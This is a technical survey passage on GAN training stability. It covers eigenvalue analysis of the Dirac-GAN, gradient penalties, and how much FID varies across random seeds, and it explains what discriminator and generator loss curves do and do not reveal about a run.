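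With step size $h$, an eigenvalue $\mu$ gives the multiplier $1+h\mu$. Here the multipliers are $1\pm\tfrac12hi$. Their absolute value is above 1 for every $h$, which agrees with the outward spiral.

Updating the networks in turn, as Inkawhich's tutorial does, removes the growth but not the rotation. Mescheder and colleagues calculate that the multipliers then have an absolute value of exactly 1 for step sizes up to a limit, and in their simulations the pair cycled steadily. Extra discriminator updates only change the speed of rotation. They also found that giving the networks different learning rates didn't help.

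The non-saturating loss has the same eigenvalues, but the terms that the linearization ignores pull weakly toward the equilibrium. In continuous time, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as long. With simultaneous steps of size $h$, this pull balances the outward drift at a radius of about $\sqrt{2h}$, or 0.45 for $h=0.1$, so the generator ends up permanently orbiting the equilibrium.

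### From two weights to a network

Mescheder and colleagues trace the Dirac-GAN's circling to its data occupying a thin surface, as images probably do, rather than to its having only two weights. Once the generator matches the data, every sample that the discriminator scores lies on the surface. The discriminator's loss therefore doesn't penalize a slope perpendicular to the surface, and such a slope pushes samples off it. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that, under suitable assumptions, GAN training converges near the equilibrium when the data spread smoothly through the whole space. The Dirac-GAN shows that this proof doesn't carry over to data on a thin surface.

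Even data that are only nearly thin cause trouble. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, trained small networks on eight tight clusters arranged in a circle. Simultaneous training jumped from cluster to cluster without converging, and most of the Jacobian's eigenvalues near the equilibrium lay very close to the imaginary axis. For an eigenvalue $-a\pm bi$, simultaneous updates converge only if

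$$h<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With $b=0.5$, the step size limit is 2 when $a=0.5$ and about 0.008 when $a=0.001$. So training can converge in theory but still need steps too small to be practical.

Their remedy, consensus optimization, adds a penalty on the size of both networks' gradients, which shifts the eigenvalues to the left. On CIFAR-10 images, the losses became almost constant with this method but fluctuated strongly with ordinary alternating training. The inception score, an image-quality measure based on the Inception classifier, improved at a comparable rate under both methods and ended only slightly higher with consensus optimization. Only the alternating run used batch normalization, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that fluctuating losses don't necessarily mean slow progress.

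### How the penalties R1 and R2 work

If the missing ingredient is a cost for sloping at the equilibrium, the direct fix is to add one. Mescheder and colleagues propose two gradient penalties:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's raw score, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope at real samples, and R2 penalizes it at generated ones. Both are zero-centered, meaning they pull the slope toward 0. The better-known penalty for Wasserstein GANs pulls it toward a nonzero value, so the discriminator keeps moving the generator after the generator has matched the real data, and the Dirac-GAN doesn't converge with this penalty.

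In the Dirac-GAN, both penalties equal $\gamma\psi^2/2$. They put $-\gamma$ in the lower right corner of the Jacobian, and the eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}.$$

Every positive $\gamma$ makes both real parts negative. The table uses $f'(0)=\tfrac12$, and the step limit follows from the inequality above.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Largest convergent step size | Motion near the equilibrium |
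|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | none | circles |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | 0.4 | slow inward spiral |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | 4 | direct approach |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | 0.2 | direct but slow |

A stronger penalty helps only up to $\gamma=2|f'(0)|$, where the rotation disappears. Beyond that, one eigenvalue moves back toward 0, because the penalty keeps the discriminator nearly flat and so gives the generator little gradient to learn from.

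In the Dirac-GAN the penalty works from any starting point in continuous time, since $\theta^2+\psi^2$ now changes at the rate $-2\gamma\psi^2$. For general networks, the theorem covers only starting points near an equilibrium, whereas an actual run starts from random weights, which are far from it. The proof uses a linear approximation of the dynamics that is accurate only near the equilibrium, and it doesn't give the size of that region. It also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data, and that the learning rate is small enough. Mescheder and colleagues leave the effect of finite samples to future work.

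In image experiments on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on 1,024-pixel photographs of celebrities, the paper's GANs quickly suffered mode collapse without a penalty but trained stably with R1. This shows that R1 helps, but not that it does so by moving eigenvalues, because the paper did not measure eigenvalues in those networks.

### The relativistic pairing loss

Huang and colleagues extended this analysis to the relativistic pairing loss. Previous work had shown that this loss has no bad local minima corresponding to dropped modes, and that there is a path to the solution along which the loss never rises. Huang and colleagues point out that gradient descent won't necessarily find this path.

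In the Dirac-GAN, the loss depends on the difference between the scores $\psi\theta$ and $\psi\cdot0$, so the objective is $f(\psi\theta)$. This differs from the earlier objective only by a constant, so the gradients are identical, and without a penalty $\theta$ and $\psi$ circle as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training with R1 or R2 converges locally for general networks, using nearly the same argument. The main change is that the equilibrium discriminator may take any constant value on the data instead of 0, since only differences between scores matter.

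Their own experiments show the limits of a local guarantee. Both Stacked MNIST runs that diverged used R1 alone, and changing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not stop the relativistic version from diverging. R1 flattens the discriminator at real samples, which does little to control it at generated samples early in training, when the two are far apart. In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient exploded at the generated samples. Using R1 and R2 together made training stable. Either penalty is sufficient under the theorem, so it can't explain why training needed both.

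### Theory and methods from 2026

Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, analyze the whole course of training rather than only its end. Their data consist of a few hidden features plus noise in $n$ dimensions. The generator is linear, and the discriminator scores a sample by the squared length of its projection onto a few directions. They track how well the true, generated and discriminator directions line up. As $n$ grows, these overlaps follow a fixed differential equation, with an expected error of at most $C/\sqrt n$, where $C$ depends on the length of training.

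The equation implies that learning works only when a feature's strength (its average squared size) falls within a certain range. If the generator assumes the correct feature strengths, the noise level is 1, and the learning rates are 0.1 for the discriminator and 0.01 for the generator, that range is 0.1 to 2. The generator never learns a weaker feature, and a stronger one makes perfect recovery unstable. Stability also depends on how the features combine. In one example, Bond and Doğan kept all the strengths fixed and rotated the generator's assumed feature directions relative to the true ones. Perfect recovery became unstable at about 34 degrees.

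Simulations match the equation closely. Bond and Doğan also trained the linear model on three image collections, but only to compare directions in the data, and they make no claim about image quality. Their results are exact for this model but are only hypotheses for deeper networks.

The other two works propose training methods. Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, treat the weights as a moving physical system and add a control term with two parts. The first damps the motion, with strength $\lambda$, and the second feeds each network's motion into the other's update, with strength $\beta$. They give a theorem that the velocity of the weights decays exponentially if $\lambda$ exceeds twice a bound on the objective's second derivatives. This doesn't guarantee convergence to the equilibrium, because weights at rest in the controlled system stay at rest, even away from the equilibrium.

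The theorem adds the control term to the acceleration, but the algorithm adds it to the weight update itself. In the algorithm, the damping only multiplies each network's own gradient by $1-\lambda$, like a lower learning rate, so any stabilization must come from the cross term. For the Dirac-GAN, the eigenvalues are $f'(0)\,(-\beta\pm(1-\lambda)i)$ if a high score means "real", but $f'(0)\,(\beta\pm(1-\lambda)i)$ if it means "generated". The same positive $\beta$ therefore damps the circling under the first labeling and amplifies it under the second. Luo and colleagues report an inward spiral and leave the stability of the discrete updates to future work.

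Most modern GANs keep a running average of the generator's weights and use the averaged copy to produce the final images. Averaging over an orbit gives a point nearer its center, but the generator being trained keeps circling. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) adds a loss that penalizes the perceptual difference between the images that the current generator and the averaged copy make from the same latent vector. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty becomes $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\theta-\phi)^2$, where $\phi$ is the averaged weight and $\alpha$ the strength. A standard test shows that all eigenvalues of the three-variable Jacobian have negative real parts for any $\alpha>0$, but the proof covers only this linearized model in continuous time.

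Both methods improved FID in most of the image tests. The StyleGAN2-ADA rows use a version of StyleGAN2 designed for limited data.

| Method | Base model and images | FID without it | FID with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control term | StyleGAN2-ADA, CIFAR-10 | 3.37 | 2.91 |
| Control term | StyleGAN2-ADA, cats at 256 pixels | 10.48 | 8.18 |
| Control term | StyleGAN2-ADA, faces at 1,024 pixels | 7.81 | 5.46 |
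| Self-distillation | StyleGAN2-ADA, faces at 256 pixels | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Self-distillation | ProjectedGAN, faces at 256 pixels | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| Self-distillation | StyleNAT, faces at 256 pixels | 2.17 | 2.27 |

The control-term results are the best of nine settings per data set, compared with a single baseline. Two of the 27 settings did worse than the baseline. The ranges Luo and colleagues print next to their scores show how much FID oscillated during the last day of training, not how much it varied between seeds. Self-distillation took about 59% more time for StyleGAN2-ADA and 51% more for ProjectedGAN.

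Nowinowski and Krawiec also measured how much a generator's output changes during training. They fed the same latent vectors to checkpoints from 20% to 100% of the way through a run and computed the average perceptual distance between the resulting images. The distance was 0.375 for StyleGAN2-ADA on faces, and self-distillation lowered it to 0.295. Without self-distillation, the face produced by one latent vector changed drastically between checkpoints. So the generator's output keeps changing late in image training, though this measurement can't distinguish circling from steady drift.

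### How small differences could grow

On a bowl-shaped loss surface, gradient descent erases the small differences that random seeds introduce between runs. With a curvature of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks the gap between two runs by 5%. In the Dirac-GAN with simultaneous updates, the gap near the equilibrium follows the same linear rule as the weights, so each step multiplies it by $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$, and it doubles in about 555 steps at the same step size.

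Runs can also drift apart without spiraling outward. In continuous time, a Dirac-GAN run takes 12.97 time units to complete a lap on a circle of radius 1 and 13.15 on a circle of radius 1.1. Two runs that start side by side on these circles are on opposite sides of the data after about 35 laps. If both are stopped then, one generator could be too far left and the other too far right, although their starting radii differed by only 10%.

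Even a stable equilibrium can amplify a disturbance for a while. For example, in the system $dx/dt=-x+10y$ and $dy/dt=-2y$, both eigenvalues are negative, but a disturbance of size 1 in $y$ raises $x$ to 2.5 before both die away. Bond and Doğan found such temporary growth in their linear GAN, at rotations where perfect recovery was still stable. However, their main theorem shows that when $n$ is large, runs that start with the same overlaps follow nearly the same path over a fixed training length, whatever the random draws.

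The same thing could happen in image GANs, because a small change in the generator's samples alters the discriminator's next update, which in turn alters the generator's. This is conjecture, since none of these works tracks the gap between two image-training runs. A spread in final FID across seeds wouldn't show that this coupling is the cause, because ordinary classifiers also end up with different weights under different seeds, and they train without an opponent. A direct test would train two copies of an image GAN on identical batches, starting from very slightly different weights, and measure the gap between their outputs at each checkpoint. Repeating this with the discriminator frozen would show how much of the gap's growth depends on the two networks responding to each other.

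## How much do results differ between random seeds?

The FID of a well-tuned GAN typically varies by 2 to 5% when only the seed changes, and some training recipes fail outright in a sizable share of runs.

### Fifty retrainings of seven GANs

Lucic and colleagues compared seven GAN losses. All used the same network architectures, except that BEGAN's discriminator was an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input) of about the same size. For each loss and data set, they trained one model with each of 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of discriminator updates per generator update. They computed each model's FID every five epochs, comparing 10,000 generated images with 10,000 test images, and kept the lowest value.

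They then took the combination with the lowest FID and retrained it 50 times, changing only the initial weights. The best score from 100 single runs is partly luck, and the new runs show what those settings achieve on average. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Its last column is calculated from the mean and standard deviation, as explained below.

| GAN | Mean FID | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Expected best of 10 runs |
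|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 55.2 | 2.3 | 4.2% | 51.7 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 55.8 | 0.9 | 1.6% | 54.4 |
| Non-saturating | 58.5 | 1.9 | 3.2% | 55.6 |
| DRAGAN (cross-entropy with a penalty near real data) | 69.8 | 2.0 | 2.9% | 66.7 |
| BEGAN | 71.4 | 1.6 | 2.2% | 68.9 |
| Minimax | 72.7 | 3.6 | 5.0% | 67.2 |
| Least squares | 87.1 | 47.5 | 55% | not meaningful |

Lucic and colleagues left outliers out of these averages and starred the combinations of loss and dataset where outliers were significant, such as the least-squares loss on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces. Most outliers were severe mode collapses or failed runs, so the averages describe the runs that worked. The key to their table has a separate mark for failure rates of up to 20%. At a 20% failure rate, someone who trains five models has a 67% chance of getting at least one useless generator.

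The least-squares result on CIFAR-10 has no star, but its standard deviation of 47.5 almost certainly means that the average includes failed runs. For example, if 10% of the runs failed with an FID near 230 and the rest scored around 71, the mean and standard deviation would match the reported values, yet no run would have scored near 87.

Lucic and colleagues call most of the models relatively robust to initialization, but say the variance is large enough to matter in any comparison. They kept the order of the data fixed when retraining, so changing the seed for everything would probably spread the scores further.

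The Wasserstein GAN scored 3.3 points better on average than the non-saturating GAN. With fifty runs of each, the two means are accurate to within a few tenths of a point, so the difference is real for these settings. But if the scores are normally distributed, a single non-saturating run beats a single Wasserstein run about 13% of the time. Comparing the averages of five runs each reduces this to less than 1%.

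### The best of several runs

Researchers often report the best run rather than the average one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected lowest score among $k$ runs is

$$\mu-c_k\sigma,\qquad c_k=k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The multiplier $c_k$ is 0.85 for 3 runs, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 2.25 for 50.

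For the non-saturating GAN, the best of 10 runs should therefore score about $58.5-1.54\times1.9=55.6$, roughly level with the average Wasserstein run at 55.2. The best of 50 should score about 54.2. A lab that trains 50 non-saturating GANs and reports the lowest FID would seem to beat one that trains a single Wasserstein GAN, although its method is 3.3 points worse on average.

Taking the minimum also favors methods whose results vary more. The two Wasserstein versions differ by only 0.6 in mean FID, but the plain one leads by 2.7 in the best of 10 runs because its standard deviation is more than twice as large. Someone who can do only one run might reasonably prefer the version with the gradient penalty.

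These figures assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which fits the least-squares runs badly. They also describe the error from reporting the best score as if it represented the method. Keeping the best of ten generators is still sensible for someone who needs only one, and a later section covers how to do it.

Trying more combinations of settings, like trying more seeds, can only lower the best FID found so far, so a minimum can't be interpreted without knowing how many attempts were made. Lucic and colleagues call it meaningless to report the minimum alone, and ask researchers to compare the distribution of the minimum FID at a fixed computing budget. To estimate it, they drew $k$ results at random from the 100 runs of each model and recorded the lowest, repeating this 5,000 times for each $k$. No loss consistently beat the others. A "bad" model with a large budget could beat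 a "good" one with a small budget, and when the budget was small, the differences between models were not statistically significant.

### Runs that split into two groups

Results from different seeds can split into separate groups, which is a worse problem than scatter around a mean. In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) trained ten GANs on handwritten digits, changing only the random initialization, and the runs fell into a good group and a bad one.

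One study tracked the generator's condition number, which measures how unevenly the generator responds to small changes in its latent vector. At a given latent vector, it is the ratio of the largest squared response to the smallest, for changes of the same small size in different directions. The condition number rose quickly at the start of every run. In roughly half of the runs it then fell, and in the other half it stayed high or kept climbing.

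The four runs with the lowest condition numbers also had the four best scores on both FID and a version of the inception score, each computed with a digit classifier. Odena and colleagues also drew 360 samples from each generator and counted how many showed the least common digit. Generators with high condition numbers often produced none of that digit, and across the ten models the correlation between condition number and this count was −0.86.

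Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how common failure is. If five of ten failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The same experiment on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another photograph dataset, produced similar groups of runs, but the failures were worse. In some runs the inception score never rose above 1, its lowest possible value. A few runs fell between the groups.

Adversarial training also seems to contribute to the split. Odena and colleagues trained ten variational autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing data and have no discriminator, and compared how these runs and ten GAN runs responded to their latent vectors. The autoencoder runs were almost indistinguishable from one another, while the GAN runs differed widely.

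To test whether the condition number affects quality, they added a penalty called Jacobian Clamping. The generator receives each latent vector twice, once with a small random change, and the penalty applies when the picture changes too much or too little relative to that change. With the penalty, all ten runs on digits, all ten on STL-10 and nine of ten on CIFAR-10 scored about as well as the best runs without it. The best runs did not improve, so the penalty helped by preventing bad runs.

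This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but weaker evidence that a low condition number means a good generator. As a counterexample, Odena and colleagues trained a generator without a discriminator to memorize 10,000 images, half of them copies of one image of a 4. It produced poor samples and missed most digits, yet it had a lower condition number than the good GANs.

About half of these runs went wrong, whereas most of the tuned GANs above had a standard deviation of only a few percent. Odena and colleagues took their settings from the original DCGAN paper, while Lucic and colleagues chose the best of 100 combinations for each data set and then removed outliers. Tuning may mostly select settings that rarely fail, though neither group tested this. The training setup clearly matters, since Odena and colleagues found little variation between runs of a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient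 penalty and five discriminator updates per generator update, but the same GAN collapsed with one update unless they added their own penalty.

If half of all runs fail, the mean describes neither the failed runs nor the successful ones. The useful number is the chance that at least one run succeeds, which is 87.5% for three runs and about 97% for five.

### Five initializations and a median

Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019) used a protocol that needed less compute in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*. Because training is sensitive to the initial weights, they trained each model five times from different initial weights and reported the median FID. They also estimated the average lowest FID for each number of settings tried, using 1,000 simulations of a practitioner who first tries published settings and then searches for new ones. In one comparison, the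 non-saturating GAN with a gradient penalty needed at least six settings to get below an FID of 100. With spectral normalization, which divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its largest stretching factor, two settings gave a better result.

The median of five runs resists outliers, which helps when comparing methods but hides failures. If each run has a 20% chance of failing, three or more of the five will fail only about 6% of the time, so the median almost always comes from a successful run. Readers can't tell how often runs fail unless the failure count appears with the median.

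Kurach and colleagues also note that fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same result. Some GPU operations are random even when the initial weights and the data order are the same, and turning off the optimizations that cause this often makes training about ten times slower.

### The FID Lottery

The most detailed measurement of seed effects uses flow-matching networks rather than GANs. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred of these networks on ImageNet at 256 pixels, using roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. A flow-matching network learns to turn noise into an image in many small steps. It trains by regression on known targets and has no discriminator.

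The central experiment by Dufour and colleagues separates the effects of two random seeds. The training seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data and the random noise that the loss adds to images at each training step. The sampling seed determines the noise from which a trained network generates its 50,000 test images. They trained 25 networks with the same recipe but different training seeds, and computed the FID of each with 10 sampling seeds, for 250 scores in total.

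The 250 FID scores, from 25 networks with 10 sampling seeds each, averaged 34.74. The best was 33.59 and the worst was 35.69, a gap of 2.10 points from seeds alone. The standard deviation of average FID across the 25 networks was 0.438, or about 1.3% of the mean. Across the 10 sampling seeds of one network, the standard deviation was 0.137, or about 0.4%. The standard deviation from retraining was therefore 3.2 times that from resampling.

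Researchers commonly generate several sets of images from one network and report an error bar, but this measures only the variation from sampling, which is the smaller effect. Using ten times as many sampling seeds would shrink the error bar by a factor of 3.2, but would give no information about the score a second training run would get. The ratio also implies that training differences account for about 91% of the variance in a single FID score, so most of a lucky network's lead is real and would persist with a fresh set of samples.

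Another study of generators other than GANs supports the same conclusion. *Can Deep Generative Models Reproduce Non-Stationary Gaussian Random Fields?* (2026) retrained each of its models under five seeds, and some metrics varied more than resampling from one checkpoint had suggested. For one model, an estimated variance was slightly above its reference value at the original checkpoint but slightly below it on average across seeds.

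Dufour and colleagues next varied one source of randomness at a time and kept the others fixed.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% |
| Training noise only | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 | 67% |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 51% |
| Only GPU rounding differences | 0.047 | 11% |

The three main sources of variation overlap. If they were independent, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.50, which is 14% above the measured value. Changing only the data order usually gave nearly identical scores, but occasionally produced a bad run.

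The last row comes close to the test of nearly identical copies proposed at the end of the previous section. Its 24 runs shared every seed and differed only in the order in which several GPUs added up rounded numbers. The models trained without an opposing network. Their weights ended about 5 to 6% apart, but their FIDs differed by less than the sampling noise.

They also looked for initial weights that are good in general by combining 10 initializations with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. The initialization with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the rankings from two pairings had an average correlation of 0.36, so a single win is weak evidence that an initialization is worth reusing.

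More training and larger networks did not remove the spread in FID between seeds. For four network sizes at checkpoints from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation was between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest network, the best run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the worst run reached after 2 million.

Early rankings of the runs only weakly predicted the final ones. At 200,000 steps, 10% of the way through training, the rank correlation with the final order was between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on network size (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). By 1.1 million steps, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. Stopping the runs that look worst at 10% of training would therefore discard some that would have finished among the best.

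The ranking also depended on classifier-free guidance, a setting at generation time that pushes images toward their class label. When Dufour and colleagues tuned it for every pair of seeds, the spread fell from 1.26% to 0.67%, but 8 of the 25 networks moved at least five places in the ranking.

The paper recommends three different thresholds for a meaningful difference: about 1.3% in the abstract, about 2% in the advice to practitioners, and 3 to 4% in the discussion of scale. The largest is the right one for comparing two single runs. If single-run results have a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.8%. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than 1.3% about half the time, by more than 2% about 28% of the time, and by more than 3.6% less than 5% of the time.

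### What carries over to GANs

The same experimental design applies directly to GANs, which also have training seeds and sampling seeds. Error bars from resampling one generator would also miss the differences between training runs. The 1.3% figure does not apply to GANs, because Dufour and colleagues present it as a calibration target for their own combination of network, loss, data and metric.

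The breakdown by source doesn't transfer to GANs either. The largest source in their networks, the noise that the flow-matching loss adds at every step, has no exact counterpart in a GAN. The nearest equivalent is the fresh batch of latent vectors drawn at each update, which affects both the discriminator and the generator.

GANs probably vary more between seeds than flow-matching networks do. Changing only the initial weights gave an FID spread of 0.85% in the flow-matching networks and 1.6 to 5.0% in Lucic and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, excluding the least-squares GAN. The comparison is loose because the GANs are years older, were trained on different images, and had their FID computed from a fifth as many samples.

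The distribution of scores across seeds also differs in shape between flow matching and GANs. The flow-matching scores closely followed a bell curve, so a mean and standard deviation summarized them well. GAN runs can also collapse, and when some do, the summary also needs the number of failed runs.

If results vary between seeds with a spread of 3%, two single runs of the same GAN would differ by more than 4.6% nearly 30% of the time. Self-distillation appeared to make StyleNAT 4.6% worse, so that difference could come from seeds alone.

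Early rankings are very likely unreliable for GANs too. One of the ten GANs that Odena and colleagues trained on digits moved from the bad group to the good one partway through training, and its scores improved along with its condition number.

### GAN experiments from 2026

Recent GAN studies that repeat runs use far fewer seeds, and the spread they find can depend heavily on the amount of training data. In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) benchmarked generators including CTGAN, a GAN for tables, using an analysis plan he fixed in advance. He tuned each generator and then ran it with five seeds. He trained three classifiers on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. The score was their average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

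On one set of hospital records, CTGAN scored 0.534 ± 0.144 with 1,000 training rows and 0.875 ± 0.004 with 2,000. Classifiers trained on 1,000 real rows varied by only 0.002, so the variation came from the generator. The spread between seeds on a large data set may therefore greatly understate the spread on a small one. Across the whole benchmark, the gap between the two best methods was smaller than the variation between seeds in 81% of the combinations of data set and size.

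*A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI* (Haider and Figini, 2026) uses GANs to make extra training images for a classifier that sorts brain scans into three kinds of tumor and healthy brains. It compares a generator containing a simulated quantum circuit with an ordinary one of almost the same size, both trained as Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty. The main results average over eight classifier seeds, but each generator was trained only once per data size, and all eight classifiers used the same synthetic images.

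Haider and Figini retrained the generators in a side experiment, with three seeds each, using 5% and 10% of the data. The classifier's accuracy changed by at most 0.023 at 5% and 0.010 at 10%, about as much as between classifier seeds. They infer that more data can only reduce the variation, which is plausible but untested.

Classifier accuracy is also only a rough measure of how the seeds affected the generators. With 5% of the data, each generator's images were blurry and nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.95 for the ordinary generator and 0.98 for the quantum one, where 1 means the same image. The classifier also trained on real scans, and the synthetic images barely changed its accuracy at any data size, so its accuracy could be similar across the three seeds even if all three generators had collapsed.

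## What can the loss curves still reveal?

Loss curves are useful for spotting broken runs, since a breakdown usually causes a large, sudden change in at least one loss. They are a poor way to rank working runs, which can have nearly identical losses and very different generators.

*GAN Training Pitfalls* (Fuge, 2025), a chapter of a university textbook, reports numbers from three training runs on a simple dataset of points in a plane that form a ring of clusters. After each epoch, the program scores the variety of 2,048 generated points, with higher scores for more variety. The runs differ in the learning rates of the two networks, and one also uses spectral normalization in the discriminator.

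| Run | Epoch | Discriminator's loss | Generator's loss | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's learning rate 100 times the generator's | 40 | 0.331 | 3.036 | 0.307 |
| Same run | 80 | 0.388 | 2.256 | 0.062 |
| Generator's learning rate 10 times the discriminator's | 120 | 1.370 | 0.731 | 0.343 |
| Spectral normalization, discriminator's learning rate 5 times the generator's | 40 | 1.370 | 0.703 | 4.585 |
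| Same run | 240 | 1.382 | 0.697 | 4.610 |

The loss curves gave a useful warning about the first run, whose losses were far from the no-skill values of 1.386 and 0.693. But similar losses can hide large differences in diversity. The slow discriminator at epoch 120 and the normalized one at epoch 40 have the same loss to three decimals, yet one generator's points are 13 times as varied by the diversity score. In the first run, the generator's loss fell by a quarter between epochs 40 and 80 while diversity fell by a factor of five. These are single runs on toy data, and the score depends only on the generated points, so it doesn't measure whether they fall on the ring.

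### Five patterns and their causes

Each of the usual warning patterns has more than one possible cause, and telling them apart requires a second measurement. In the table, the gradient norm is the overall size of a network's gradient at one step, and a fixed sample grid is a set of images made from the same latent vectors at every checkpoint.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Measurement that tells them apart |
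|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's loss near zero, generator's loss climbing | (a) A bug makes generated images easy to spot; (b) the discriminator learns too fast; (c) the discriminator has memorized its training images; (d) nothing is wrong | (a) Shape and value range of a real and a generated batch; (b) norm of the gradient that reaches the generator; (c) discriminator's accuracy on held-out real images; (d) a sample grid that keeps improving |
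| Both losses flat at their reference values | (a) The generator matches the data; (b) the discriminator is too weak to find the flaws; (c) the discriminator separates the two sets, but its scores are off-center | (a, b) Variety in a large set of samples; (c) average scores of real and generated batches, logged separately |
| Swings that keep widening | (a) The networks circle each other; (b) the learning rate is too high for a run that would otherwise settle; (c) the generator jumps between modes | (a, b) A restart with lower learning rates, which ends the swings in (b) but only slows their growth in (a); (c) a sample grid saved every few hundred steps |
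| Sudden spike | (a) One unusual batch; (b) training collapse; (c) an oversized optimizer step | (a, b) Samples a few hundred steps later; (c) spikes that recur, and stop after a change to the optimizer's settings |
| Non-numeric values (NaN or infinity) | (a) The logarithm of a probability that has rounded to 0; (b) overflow or division by almost zero in low-precision arithmetic; (c) diverging weights | (a) A rerun that computes the loss from raw scores; (b) a rerun from the last checkpoint in higher precision; (c) gradient norms that grew over many earlier steps |

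Some bugs produce the same loss curves as a discriminator that is too strong, so it makes sense to rule them out first, which takes one line of code. *Training GANs the right way* (Beckham, 2021) gives two examples from small-image GANs. If real pixels run from −1 to 1 and generated ones from 0 to 1, the discriminator can separate them by their range alone. If the generator makes 32-pixel images and the real ones have 28 pixels, the generator's loss climbs extremely high.

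Adam, the usual optimizer for GANs, can cause spikes too. It divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, ε. Beckham warns that PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸ can make the loss explode periodically late in training. This is plausible because, with Adam's averaging constants at the common values of 0 and 0.999, one large gradient after a long stretch of tiny ones can produce a step about 32 times the learning rate. A larger ε shrinks that step.

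Rounding explains many non-numeric loss values. In 32-bit arithmetic, a raw score above about 17 gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1, so $\log(1-D)$ becomes the logarithm of 0. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens above about 8. Computing the loss directly from the raw score, as Fuge's code does, avoids the problem.

### Testing the tutorial rules

Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Identify Unstable Models When Training Generative Adversarial Networks* states the rules of thumb that many beginners learn. The tutorial trains a GAN on 5,851 handwritten 8s for 450 updates and uses that run as its example of stable training. According to the tutorial, the discriminator's loss should be about 0.5 on real images and about 0.5 on generated ones, the generator's loss should be between 0.5 and 2, and the discriminator should classify 70 to 80% of images correctly. It treats oscillating losses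 as a sign of mode collapse and a discriminator loss near zero as a sign that training has failed, but warns that the values vary between problems.

Bad runs can have losses within the tutorial's stable ranges. Fuge's slow-discriminator run produced images with low diversity, yet its loss was about 0.69 per half for the discriminator and 0.73 for the generator, both within those ranges. The tutorial's own example of mode collapse ended with generator losses between 0.68 and 1.35, also inside the stable range. The discriminator's accuracy was a better sign of the problem, since it recognized 81 to 100% of the generated images in the last five logged steps.

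The rule that oscillating losses indicate mode collapse has some basis, because a generator that jumps between modes makes the losses swing. The tutorial produced its example by cutting the latent vector to a single number, and the generator's loss then rose and fell about every 25 updates. But a generator with one latent number can only trace a curve through the space of images, so the lack of variety came from its design. Losses can also swing without mode collapse, as they do in the Dirac-GAN, whose data have only one mode. And in Fuge's first run, both losses barely moved between epochs 80 and 120 while diversity stayed at 0.062.

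The rule about zero has exceptions. According to the tutorial, some runs recover after many updates with the loss at zero, and the largest GANs of 2018 are more direct counterexamples.

### Training collapse in BigGAN

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, trained on ImageNet with the hinge loss. The discriminator's loss approached zero while the images were still improving. Training then collapsed, typically after about 200,000 updates. Sample quality dropped from its best to its worst within a few hundred updates, and an upward jump in the discriminator's loss marked the collapse.

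The hinge loss helps explain how the generator could keep learning. Its generator loss is the raw score with the sign flipped, so the generator's signal doesn't fade as the discriminator becomes more confident, whereas under the minimax loss it does. BigGAN also uses spectral normalization in both networks, which limits how sharply the score can change. Beckham concludes from such limits that there is no need to weaken the discriminator, and that training it for more steps than the generator should help.

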